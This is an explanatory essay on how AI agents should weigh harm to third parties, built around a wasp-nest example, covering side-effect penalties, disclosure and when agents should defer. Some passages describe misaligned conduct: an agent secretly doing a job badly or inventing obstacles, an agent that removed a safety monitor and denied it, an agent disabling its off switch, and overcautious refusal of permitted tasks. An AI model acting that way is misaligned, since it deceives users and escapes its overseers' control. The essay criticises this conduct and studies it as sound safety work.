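An agent that had the nest destroyed would pass a test of unauthorised changes, because the user authorised the removal. A test for this problem would need to count harm to people who had no say in the decision. Agents might struggle with the problem because, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), they have no "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom they serve, whom else their actions might affect and what they owe to each.

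AI companies have written rules on the subject, but models may not follow them. In guidance quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic compares its Claude models to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. OpenAI has a rule on side effects. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's public test of how well its models follow its rules, but the test covers only text conversations. OpenAI checks the behaviour of agents internally.

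### Penalties for side effects

Researchers were studying side effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries different actions and learns from numerical rewards, long before language models could carry out tasks for users. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its reward depends only on the box, it will probably knock over a vase that is in the way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything that a robot might damage. One solution the paper discusses is a general penalty for changing the environment.

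"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that side effects are probably bad on average, because the present state of the world may reflect what people want. That argument is weaker for a wasp nest in a shed than for a vase in a room, since nobody put the nest there on purpose. The paper also treats side effects as only a stand-in for what matters, harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

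To penalise change, a designer has to decide what to compare the world with and how to measure the difference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that getting either choice wrong can make an agent behave strangely. They started from this general formula:

*total reward = reward for the task − β × deviation from the baseline*

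The baseline is the state of the world that the designer chooses for comparison, and β determines how much deviating from it matters.

The obvious baseline, the world as it was when the agent started, gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would happen anyway. In one simulation, an agent took a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. The same baseline would give an agent dealing with a wasp nest a reason to keep the colony alive through the winter, when it would normally die.

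Another option is to compare the world with how it would have turned out if the agent had never done anything, but this can lead the agent to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent. An agent with this baseline could arrange for a wasp nest to be removed and then look for a way to bring the wasps back.

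The solution was to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized only once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it later. The comparison also has to include delayed effects. Caterpillars, for example, might not do much damage until weeks after a nest has gone.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed measuring the difference by relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to bring about other states of the world. Suppose an agent could bring about any of four states if it did nothing, and two of them include a living nest. If it destroys the nest and can't replace it, it can reach only the other two, so the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. The measure ignores any gains in reachability. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

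A penalty like this doesn't have to prevent all irreversible actions. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette has to outweigh the penalty for breaking them. Removing the nest is like breaking the eggs if the user wants it gone, but more like breaking the vase if the user only wants to fetch the lawnmower.

### The nest in numbers

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a related method called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a list of extra goals, which the agent doesn't pursue, and penalises any action that would change how well it could pursue them:

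*penalty = sum of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)| over the extra goals*

*scale = sum of Q(doing nothing) over the extra goals*

*adjusted reward = R − λ × penalty ÷ scale*

*R* is the ordinary reward for the task. *Q* is how well the agent could do on one of the extra goals after taking the action, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The vertical bars mean an increase in *Q* counts as much as a decrease.

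Here is how it might work for the nest, with invented numbers. Destroying the nest earns a reward of 1, borrowing a mower earns 0.9 and doing nothing earns 0. There are two extra goals, saving the user money and heating the house, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Paying the pest controller would reduce the money score to 9 and leave the heating score at 10. The penalty is therefore 1 and the scale is 20, so if λ is 1, the adjusted reward for destroying the nest is:

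*1 − 1 × 1/20 = 0.95*

Borrowing a mower affects neither goal, so its reward stays at 0.9 and the agent books the pest controller.

Suppose we add a third goal, growing cabbages in a nearby garden, on which the agent could score 10 with the wasps and 6 without them. The penalty rises to 5 and the scale to 30. This reduces the reward for destroying the nest to 0.83, so the agent borrows a mower instead.

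| Extra goals, besides money and heating | Penalty ÷ scale | Reward for destroying the nest | Reward for borrowing a mower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/20 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Growing cabbages, and the agent's model includes wasps eating caterpillars | 5/30 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Growing cabbages, but the agent's model leaves out what wasps eat | 1/30 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Letting an allergic neighbour sit outside | 5/30 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

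In the third row, the designer has remembered the garden, but the agent's model of the world doesn't connect wasps with cabbages. The agent therefore expects to grow cabbages equally well without the nest, so the penalty doesn't protect the gardener. The method works only if the agent's model includes both the garden and its connection to the wasps.

The last row shows the opposite problem. Destroying the nest would help a neighbour who is allergic to stings, raising the score on that goal from 10 to 14. The formula penalises any change, so this benefit brings the same penalty as ruining the cabbages, and the agent leaves the nest alone.

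Turner and colleagues counted improvements as well as losses because an agent that expects someone to switch it off could become better able to pursue almost any goal by disabling the switch. If only losses counted, the agent would not be penalized for this. The rule therefore makes sense for keeping an agent under control, but it also discourages the agent from helping the neighbour.

The result also depends on how many unrelated goals are on the list. Suppose the designer in the cabbage example adds 27 goals that have nothing to do with wasps, each with a score of 10. The scale rises to 300 while the penalty stays at 5, so the reward for destroying the nest goes back up to 0.98. The agent destroys the nest, although the harm to the garden hasn't changed.

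Choosing λ is difficult too. In the cabbage example with three goals, the agent borrows a mower only if λ is above 0.6. But if the user has an allergic child who plays next to the shed, borrowing a mower doesn't help, and the agent ought to have the nest removed, which it will do only if λ is below 6. Any value between 0.6 and 6 works in both cases, but the range is that wide only because the example uses convenient numbers. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the useful range can be very small. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

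### Do random goals solve the problem?

Turner and colleagues tested their method in tiny grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without causing a side effect, such as getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. They generated the extra goals at random. As few as five were enough to prevent the side effect, because an action that makes one goal harder often makes many others harder too.

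Designers who use random goals still have to think about cabbages. A random goal in a grid world is a random preference over the states of that grid, and the description of each state already includes the position of the crate. If a description of the neighbourhood leaves out caterpillars, no number of random goals will add them. Amodei and colleagues had already given an example in which the description determines whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing.

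Großmann (2026) makes this point more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Judging an AI system by its consequences requires an accurate model of the world, and some of the relevant facts may be unknown or not exist yet. Before 2004, even a well-informed agent ordering diclofenac for a farmer's cattle would have had no reason to expect the drug to kill vultures.

Even with a detailed model, an agent still needs to know which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Similarly, an agent penalised for each insect killed might choose a poison that kills 20 of a neighbour's honeybees over one that kills 200 flies.

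Doing nothing isn't always safe, since a self-driving car that suddenly stops steering will probably crash. And the better an agent is at predicting consequences, the more changes it will find for any action, so a crude penalty on changes could leave a very capable agent unable to do much.

### Rewarding an agent for how others fare

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, took a more direct approach. They gave an agent part of its reward according to how well others could be expected to do after it had finished. Leaving out a discount for delay, the formula is:

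*total reward = α₁ × the agent's own reward + α₂ × the expected future value for others*

The two α's are "caring coefficients", which set how much the agent cares about itself and about others. The expected value is an average over possibilities, so the agent doesn't need to know exactly who the others are or what they want.

This fits the earlier wasp nest example well. The user gains $10 more from destroying the nest than from borrowing a mower, and the expected harm to nearby gardens is $20. If both coefficients are 1, the total is −$10, so the agent leaves the nest alone, as it would under the test based on Coase's argument. If α₂ is below 0.5, the agent destroys the nest. If α₂ is 10, it leaves the nest alone even if the user would gain $150, more than seven times the expected harm.

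In one of their simulations, two agents each needed the same key to make a box. When the first agent didn't consider the other, it kept the key and scored −24, while the other couldn't finish and scored −123. When α₂ was only slightly above 0.01, the first agent returned the key, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the other's by 90. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent let the other go first, but the combined score was no better.

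Caring too much about one person could cause trouble for somebody else. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crossed a garden whose owner hated people walking through it. An agent that cared a little about the owner went around, but one that cared a lot gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too. An agent that cared too much about the gardener with the cabbages could likewise leave the allergic neighbour with the wasps.

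To avoid disasters, the designer can also base the reward on the worst possible outcome for others, or count only losses compared with the starting point. Counting only losses stops the agent from going out of its way to do favours, but doesn't penalise it for helping the allergic neighbour.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say an agent should consider not only other people but also "reactive processes such as climate or waterways", and a wasp colony could presumably count as one. But they acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to obtain realistic values for all these others, so someone would still have to find out what the gardener's wasps are worth. They suggest that an agent might learn the values by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warn that if the values are wrong, the agent could make others worse off while appearing to help them. Values for different parties may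 also not be on comparable scales.

### Teaching language models to consider others

Researchers tested these methods mostly in simple simulations, where agents knew only what their designers had built in. Language models learn from text that includes a good deal about wasps, caterpillars and gardens, so a current model could probably explain what wasps eat if asked. The travel bookings suggest that the harder part is getting an agent to use what it knows without being asked.

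The older ideas are still influential. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty from attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, compare each proposed action with a cautious default. An overseer could in principle be assigned to consider the neighbours, although Overman and Bayati didn't test anything like that. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) extends the idea of considerate agents to newer AI systems.

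What a model learns in conversation may not carry over to its actions. Brazilek and colleagues cite work by Anthropic researchers in which standard chat training didn't carry over reliably to new situations, but training on specially written documents improved behaviour both in chat and when the model acted as an agent. Documents about the hidden benefits of unpopular animals might therefore make agents more likely to consider those benefits. This inference is untested, and inaccurate documents would teach agents false claims like the opossum meme.

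There is less research on training language-model agents to avoid side effects than on measuring them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). That study trained small models partly on examples of actions they should not take. When it was unclear in new tasks which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions had learned to ask. Earlier work had found that models need positive examples, meaning conversations in which an agent asks for clarification. An agent that should ask whether the neighbours keep bees will probably need to see examples of agents asking such questions, as well as examples of bees being harmed.

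## What should an agent tell the user before it acts?

Once an agent has noticed that a request may leave other people worse off, it has to decide whether to tell the user. Almost everything a person buys or books affects somebody else a little, so an agent that mentioned every effect would be very annoying. But if it never mentioned any, it would sometimes leave out a fact the user would have wanted to know.

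### When a consequence is worth mentioning

Whether to speak up depends on how likely the effect is, how large it is and whether anyone can undo it. It also depends on whether the user probably knows already and whether knowing could change their choice. There seems to be no established rule for combining these, so the test below is a proposal. It extends the earlier comparison between the user's gain and the expected harm to other people:

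*value of mentioning = u × c × (p × H × r − G)*

As before, *p*, *H* and *r* are the probability, size and duration of the harm, and *G* is what the user gains by going ahead instead of taking the next-best option. The new terms are *u*, the chance that the user doesn't know about the effect, and *c*, the chance that a user who learned about it would choose differently. The agent should mention the effect if the value calculated from these terms is larger than the burden of interrupting the user.

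Take the user who wants a wasp nest destroyed in order to get at the lawnmower. In the earlier example, the expected harm to nearby gardens was $20, and this user gained only $10 more from destroying the nest than from borrowing a mower. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user doesn't know what wasps eat, and a 30% chance that knowing would lead them to borrow a mower:

*0.7 × 0.3 × ($20 − $10) = $2.10*

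The agent should mention the caterpillars, because reading a couple of sentences takes the user about 15 seconds, which costs 10 cents if their time is worth $24 an hour.

Now suppose the user says the nest is next to the swings and their child is allergic to stings. The harm to the gardens is the same, and this user is no more likely to know about it, but *G* is now thousands of dollars, so the part in brackets is negative. If the remark changed this parent's mind, it would make things worse, so the agent should book the pest controller without mentioning caterpillars.

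If the user types only "get rid of the wasps in the shed", briefly offering a borrowed mower can also help the agent find out what they need.

An agent can only guess at *u* and *c*, but it can often see that one of them is close to zero, which is enough to justify saying nothing. The formula also leaves out what the user would regret. Someone who is friends with the beekeeper next door would want to hear about a poison that kills bees, even if the total came out slightly in its favour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to minimise "bad surprises", meaning lasting bad outcomes that the user might not have intended.

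### Tobacco and wasps

In one Model Spec example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. In the reply OpenAI approves of, the model mentions heavy regulation and a competitive market, then helps with the plan. In the reply OpenAI rejects, the model says the user must address ethical concerns first and starts listing ethical questions.

An agent should tell a user who wants a wasp nest removed that wasps eat caterpillars, but it doesn't need to tell a user planning a tobacco company that smoking causes cancer. Tobacco does vastly more harm than the loss of a wasp nest, but anyone planning a tobacco company has heard that smoking kills people, so *u* is practically zero and they would learn nothing from a lecture. Many people with wasps in the shed have never heard about the caterpillars. OpenAI doesn't explain the tobacco example this way. It presents the approved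 reply as giving helpful context without a subjective moral judgment, and an agent should do the same when it talks about wasps.

OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage on this, which says a model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or "overlooked consequences" and can raise these when appropriate. But the model has to leave the decision to the user, and can't act on a guess about what they will choose.

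So an agent should ask before arranging to borrow a mower, even if it is 90% sure the user would prefer that once they heard about the caterpillars. If the user hears about them and still wants the nest gone, the agent shouldn't ask again.

The passage mostly concerns the user's own interests. One of its examples is an angry email that the user might later regret sending, but the cabbages belong to somebody else. Applying the passage to strangers is therefore an inference, though the 2025 version gives it some support. That version told models to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to people other than the user, and to assume, unless there was evidence otherwise, that users have a weak preference for kindness and the general flourishing of humanity. Such a user would presumably want to know about a harm to the neighbours that they could easily avoid.

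Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The tobacco example has the same weakness, since it doesn't cover a harm the user has never heard of.

### Three replies about the same nest

A good remark says what the effect is and how sure the agent is about it. It also gives an alternative with its price, and makes clear that the agent will go ahead if the user wants. For the user who needs the lawnmower, it could look like this:

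> A pest controller can destroy the nest on Thursday for $100. Wasps eat caterpillars, so nearby gardens might get a few more caterpillars this summer, though losing one nest may make no difference. If you mainly need the mower, you could borrow one free from the tool library and, if you can, leave the shed shut until the wasps die off in autumn. Shall I book Thursday?

The user can say yes without defending the decision. The reply mentions the inconvenience of a shut shed because the alternative, with its free mower, would otherwise sound better than it is. It gives no dollar value for the wasps because nobody has a reliable one.

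A preachy reply might contain some of the same information:

> Before I book anything, does this nest really have to go? Wasps are unfairly hated, and your neighbours depend on them to protect their gardens. Many responsible homeowners are learning to live alongside them. Are you sure you want to have them killed?

This reply states a possible effect as fact, though nobody knows whether the neighbours depend on this nest. It implies that a user who goes ahead is irresponsible, and it ends by asking them to justify themselves. It also offers no other way to reach the mower.

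An evasive reply avoids the lecture but is no more useful:

> Removing a wasp nest can affect the environment, so you may want to explore your options first. Pest controllers can also be hard to book at this time of year. Would you like some information about wasps?

The user can't tell who might lose what, and the agent hasn't offered to book anyone. The remark about availability is worse, because if the agent has already found someone free on Thursday, it is discouraging the user with a misleading obstacle instead of giving its real reason.

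OpenAI gives an example of a good reply with a structure similar to the first one. A user asks a model to unsubscribe them from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The model warns that this could be hard to undo, offers to archive the emails instead and to list the newsletters before unsubscribing, and asks whether that sounds good.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to plan and book a trip to London. The model puts its assumptions about flights, hotel and budget into one message and asks for a single confirmation. An agent booking a pest controller can do the same. If the user has to approve the date and the $100 anyway, including the sentence about caterpillars in that message adds a few seconds of reading but no extra interruption.

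Some users will have given their agent permission to spend $100 without asking. The agent could then book a pest controller's visit that the user can cancel, and mention the caterpillars in the confirmation. The visit is the irreversible step, so the user would still hear about the effect in time to cancel.

### Asking for antibiotics

There don't seem to be any studies of whether remarks like these change what people ask an AI agent to do. The closest human parallel is a patient who asks a doctor for antibiotics. The patient hopes to feel better, but unnecessary use helps bacteria become resistant, so the drugs work less well for everyone.

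The parallel is imperfect. Antibiotics don't help with a cold, so a doctor can honestly say that the patient loses nothing by going without them, but destroying a nest does get rid of the wasps. Information should therefore change fewer minds about wasps than about antibiotics, at least among users who have no good alternative.

*Effect of using an interactive booklet about childhood respiratory tract infections* (Francis, Butler and colleagues, 2009) reports a randomised trial of 558 children with illnesses such as coughs, colds and sore throats, in 61 general practices in Wales and England. In half of the trial, clinicians learned to go through an eight-page booklet with parents, who then took it home. These clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 19.5% of their patients in the trial, compared with 40.8% in practices that carried on as usual. The 95% confidence interval for the difference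 was 13.7 to 28.9 percentage points. Parents in the two groups were about equally satisfied.

The trial's main aim was to reduce repeat visits within two weeks. In the booklet group, 12.9% of children came back, compared with 16.2% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The booklet's facts may not fully explain the large fall in prescribing. Clinicians write the prescriptions, and their training encouraged them to ask parents about their worries and expectations. Francis and colleagues note that earlier research found clinicians overestimate how much parents expect antibiotics. Some of the fall may have come from clinicians learning that a parent only wanted reassurance. Similarly, an agent may spare more nests by asking what the user needs from the shed than by explaining what wasps eat.

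There is some evidence that written information works without a trained clinician. *Interventions to Influence Consulting and Antibiotic Use for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections*, a review of studies on children, describes three studies in which parents who received illustrated booklets before their child fell ill consulted doctors less often. In one, consultations fell by nearly 16% for sore throats and 13% for coughs. These parents changed their actual behavior, but they had their own reasons to avoid a pointless trip to the doctor, so the studies don't show that people will give something up for strangers.

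### Telling patients about harm to society

Sievert, Eitze and Betsch tested that more directly in *Do individual or societal consequences matter more?* (2026). In three online experiments, 3,057 women in the UK imagined seeing a doctor about a mild urinary tract infection. The doctor told some of them that overusing antibiotics makes the drugs less effective for other people, and told some that antibiotics can disrupt their own gut bacteria. A control group heard neither message.

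The message about society reduced how strongly women expected antibiotics in all three experiments. In the largest, the average fell from 5.46 to 5.08 on a seven-point scale. The pooled reduction was 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.19 to 0.50), so a typical woman who heard the message expected antibiotics less strongly than roughly 64% of those who heard neither message. The message about gut bacteria had a similar average effect but was less consistent. The researchers found no clear loss of trust in the doctor, although the first experiment couldn't rule out a very small one.

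In the third experiment, half of the women also heard about a plant-based treatment they could try first, which made them less sure about their decision. Their uncertainty averaged 2.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.07 for women whose doctor recommended only antibiotics. Explaining the harm to society reduced uncertainty from 2.66 to 2.19. The women who heard about the alternative without either explanation were the least sure. Similarly, an agent that suggests borrowing a mower without saying why may just make the user's decision harder.

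Other experiments are less encouraging. Stenlund, Appelt and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Different Message Styles about Unnecessary Antibiotics Using an Online Platform*, gave 1,073 people in the United States and Canada a story about a doctor who advises against antibiotics for mild sinusitis. A message about harm to society made people more concerned about resistance but didn't significantly reduce the number who would still ask for antibiotics, possibly because the doctor told everyone, including the control group, that antibiotics don't shorten the symptoms. People who still wanted them after that may have been hard to persuade. The message didn't seem to damage the relationship with the doctor, since people who read it were more likely to say they would recommend the doctor to a friend.

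*Effect of Social Norm Messages on US Adults' Antibiotic Use Intentions* (Thorpe, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect for colds and flu. Half of the people who saw a message without an explanation said they would want antibiotics, compared with 36.1% of those whose message explained why to avoid them. The explanation covered both antibiotic resistance and the drugs' ineffectiveness, so the study can't show whether people were thinking of themselves or others. A similar explanation about leftover antibiotics had no significant effect on whether people would keep them.

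Thorpe and colleagues also found no significant difference between saying that 62% of people don't want antibiotics and saying that 38% do. So an agent probably gains little by reporting that most people leave their wasps alone, and it would also have to make up the percentage.

A short explanation of the harm to others can probably reduce requests modestly without annoying people much, but it doesn't always work. The message experiments all measured what people said they would want or do, not what they actually requested. Antibiotic resistance can also harm the patient, while a user without a garden loses nothing when the caterpillars multiply.

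Even a fairly large effect might not be enough. In the earlier invented example, an agent's default added 280,000 nest removals a year, bringing the total to 300,000, and the wasps' pest control collapsed above 200,000. If a remark reduced the added removals by about 28%, as much as the explanation about colds reduced prescribing, the total would fall to roughly 222,000 and pest control would still collapse. If it worked as well as the booklet, which cut prescribing by 52% in its trial, the total would be about 154,000 and pest control would continue. A company relying on disclosure would have to measure how many users change their plans.

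### Telling people about snakes, bats and wasps

There is less evidence on unpopular animals, and most of it is about attitudes. In 1989, Mark Morgan and James Gramann compared several ways of teaching students about snakes. Information alone, which is all an agent can offer, improved the students' knowledge but not their attitudes. Their attitudes improved when the lessons included live snakes.

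In 2016, Eric Hoffmaster, Jennifer Vonk and Rob Mies reported some evidence that events and exhibits can teach people about bats and make them more eager to protect the animals. They described the study as preliminary, and people who choose to go to a bat event aren't typical of the public.

Neither study asked people what to do about an animal in their own home, and nobody seems to have run such an experiment with real wasp nests. An AI company could run one quite easily by showing the remark to a random half of users who ask for a pest controller.

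Attitudes may matter less for an agent than for a conservation campaign. The user who borrows a mower only has to find that alternative good enough, even if they still dislike wasps.

### Too many warnings

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider attacked the whole idea of mandatory disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They reviewed the evidence on laws that require companies and professionals to give people information about mortgages, medical treatments, contracts and many other things, and argued that these disclosures usually fail to inform people or improve their decisions. Many are too long or complicated to use. Even a short one competes with all the others people receive, so most people sensibly ignore them. Lawmakers keep adding more because a disclosure rule looks helpful and costs the government very little.

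An agent can avoid some of these problems. A mortgage form has to cover every borrower, but an agent can write two sentences about one nest and leave them out if the user's child is allergic. It can also answer follow-up questions and offer to arrange the alternative itself.

The agent's task is harder in one respect, though, because people have less reason to pay attention to a remark about caterpillars, which protects somebody else, than to a mortgage disclosure, which is supposed to protect them. If a law required agents to disclose every effect on other people, companies would probably add a standard sentence about environmental impacts, much like the evasive reply above.

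People also learn to ignore frequent warnings. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts they saw when prescribing drugs. Many of the alerts weren't relevant to the patient, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to miss one that matters. OpenAI similarly warns that an agent that asks for confirmation of trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

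A remark therefore costs more than the time it takes to read. Suppose an agent makes 100 remarks to a user in a year, and one of them would prevent $100 of harm if the user read it. If the other 99 lower the chance of the user reading it from 80% to 20%, they cause an expected loss of $60, or about 61 cents each. With the 10 cents of reading time, each trivial remark costs about 71 cents, roughly seven times the reading time alone. The remark about the lawnmower, worth $2.10, still passes the test, but one worth 50 cents no longer does.

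An agent should therefore be more selective about what it mentions than a single conversation would suggest. It should also remember what it has already told the user. A landlord who has been told that wasps eat caterpillars and had one nest destroyed anyway doesn't need to be told again when there's a nest in the next shed.

### Persuasion presented as information

A more worrying possibility is that disclosure influences users too much. The agent chooses which facts to include, how to word them and which alternative to offer, so it may be persuading users who think it is only informing them.

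Frightening people can be an effective way to persuade them. In *Seeing an apocalyptic post-antibiotic future lowers antibiotics expectations and requests*, Sirota and Juanchich (2024) showed some of their 378 participants a short film set in a future without working antibiotics. Those who saw it expected antibiotics less and were less inclined to request them for an imaginary ear infection, though this doesn't by itself show that they understood the facts. A public health campaign might reasonably use such a film, but an agent that described swarms of caterpillars stripping the neighbourhood bare would be manipulating its user, even if the user then made the better choice.

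Chatbots can also persuade people with what looks like plain information. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

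Those models were trying to change people's minds about politics. An agent that says two sentences about wasps and then offers to book the pest controller should have much less influence. The finding about accuracy is still a warning to companies. If a company rewarded its agent for every nest the user decided to keep, the agent would have a reason to exaggerate what wasps do, just as people who defend opossums exaggerated how many ticks the animals eat.

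A message that offers only a pest controller steers the user towards hiring one, even if the agent says nothing else. The agent can reduce its influence by including facts on both sides. If it knows that the neighbour is allergic to stings, and she doesn't mind the user knowing, it should mention her allergy along with the caterpillars. It should also describe both choices in the same tone, whichever it thinks is better, and make them equally easy to accept.

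A company could check for this by asking users a few weeks later what they remember about the remark and whether they are happy with their choice. If many users kept their wasp nests because they believed their neighbours' gardens depended on the wasps, the agent misled them, even if the wasps did eat many caterpillars.

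## When should an agent stop deferring to its user?

Suppose an agent has told its user that wasps eat caterpillars and has offered to borrow a lawnmower so the user can avoid the shed, but the user still wants the wasps' nest in there destroyed. The agent estimates that the neighbours would lose slightly more than the user would gain. If it defers, it books the pest controller anyway. Most people would probably want it to do that, but very few would want an agent to defer to a user who asked it to have next door's beehives poisoned overnight. People disagree about where between these two requests an agent should stop deferring, and about who should decide.

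### From booking the visit to refusing it

An agent can do more than obey or refuse. These are its main options for the nest, roughly in order of how much they interfere with the request:

1. Comply, by booking the pest controller.
2. Comply with a remark, by booking the visit and mentioning the caterpillars.
3. Propose a gentler method, such as a contractor who treats only the nest instead of spraying the whole flower bed.
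4. Ask for confirmation, and do nothing until the user replies.
5. Decline one step, by refusing to book the contractor who sprays but offering to book another.
6. Decline altogether.

The user still makes the decision under the first four options, so an agent needs much less evidence to use them than to decline.

Asking for confirmation makes the most sense when something suggests a mistake. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's rules in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks for confirmation when the bank details have changed. Likewise, if a user's photo of "wasps" shows honeybees, an agent with standing permission to book pest controllers should ask before booking one.

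An agent can decline one step and still help with a legitimate goal. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster. The model should refuse to help with the forgery but offer to explain how to appeal an insurer's decision.

If an agent is going to refuse a task, it should do so before the work starts. For example, if an agent hired a contractor to remove a wasp nest from a user's shed, then cancelled the job after the contractor had broken open the nest, the user would be left with angry wasps in the shed.

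The agent should do no more than refuse. Under the same OpenAI rules, a model can advise a user who is having trouble with a peer, but must never message the peer on its own initiative. By the same reasoning, an agent that declines to have a nest destroyed shouldn't text the gardener with the cabbages or report the user to the council.

### Secretly doing the job badly

An agent could also obstruct the user without admitting it. It might falsely report that no pest controller is free until October, or book the one with the worst reviews in the hope that the nest survives. This is considerably worse than an open refusal, even though it might save as many wasps and would avoid an argument.

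If the agent refuses openly, the user can call a pest controller or explain that a child plays next to the shed, but a user who believes the agent is handling the job will do neither, and the child may get stung.

Secrecy also hides the agent's mistakes. If the agent has overestimated how much good wasps do, an open refusal gives the user a chance to correct it, and a pattern of bad refusals will lead to complaints that the company can investigate. Deliberately poor work is harder to catch because it looks like ordinary incompetence. Once users know that an agent sometimes lies for a good cause, they also can't rely on it when it truthfully reports that everyone is busy until October.

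Companies already have trouble with agents that conceal what they have done. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows them to decline all or part of a task, but not to deliberately do worse work while pretending to do their best.

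It is harder to say when an agent is hiding options, because every shortlist leaves something out. An agent that shows three pest controllers out of 40 may omit one for the user's benefit, because he is expensive or lives too far away. But if it omits one for somebody else's benefit, such as to protect a neighbour's bees, it should tell the user that it has left out a firm that sprays whole flower beds. The user can then ask for that firm. A human agent who kept quiet would often be breaking American agency law, which requires agents to pass on facts that they know the principal would want.

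Critics of the bullfight test make a similar demand of companies. If a travel company doesn't want to sell bullfight tickets, they argue, it should openly tell customers that it has excluded those tickets. The test doesn't reward this disclosure, because it scores only the booking.

OpenAI requires its models to tell users when they have left out content because of local legal requirements. But it lets a shop that builds an agent on its models tell the agent not to bring up competitors' products. People expect a shop to promote its own goods, so this is unlikely to mislead them. However, they have no reason to expect a general-purpose agent to filter pest controllers by whether they harm the neighbour's bees.

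### The case for deferring

OpenAI argues for deference in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow a chain of command, even when some people disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

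OpenAI doesn't expect smarter models to solve this problem. Intelligence alone doesn't determine how much a stranger's cabbages should count against a user's wish for a quiet shed. Smarter models can often do without detailed rules in mathematics because there is a right answer to find.

The chain of command ranks instructions by authority. In the October 2025 version, root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation, not even OpenAI through a system message. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change those. Instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on the models) rank third, and instructions from users rank fourth. Guidelines come last, and a model can set them aside because of the context alone. OpenAI also places some of its own defaults at the user level, which a user or developer can override by explicitly asking for something else.

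One root rule, "No other objectives", allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. It rules out trying to sell upgrades for OpenAI or avoid being shut down, and acting as an "enforcer of laws or morality". So an agent under this rule can't make protecting wasps its own goal. The 2025 version also bars models from refusing a request unless the chain of command requires it.

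The neighbours still matter, because under another root rule a model should consider the plausible preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction. If the user hasn't said which of two contractors to use, the agent can consider the interests of the beekeeper next door when choosing. But the gardener's interests can't justify keeping a nest that the user has clearly asked the agent to have destroyed. The agent may politely object, as a conscientious employee would, but must then respect the user's decision.

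Critics of the bullfight test argue that an agent that refuses to book a bullfight is aligned with an animal-rights activist instead of its user. They ask whether an agent that may refuse to hurt sentient beings may also refuse to book a trip to Israel, or to design a flyer for Donald Trump or an abortion clinic, since some people believe each of these does serious harm. They object that the user would have to trust the morals of whoever trained the agent, possibly a political opponent or a company that gives in to the loudest pressure groups. They also point out that a word processor saves a document even if it might help somebody oppress others.

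One reply is that refusal should depend on confidence. On this view, an agent should refuse if an action is very likely to do direct harm and has little benefit, but only mention its concerns if the harm is remote or uncertain. Such an agent would book the trip to Israel and refuse to help make anthrax. The critics answer that more confidence about the facts can't settle a disagreement about values, because someone who gives no moral weight to bulls already knows what happens to the bull.

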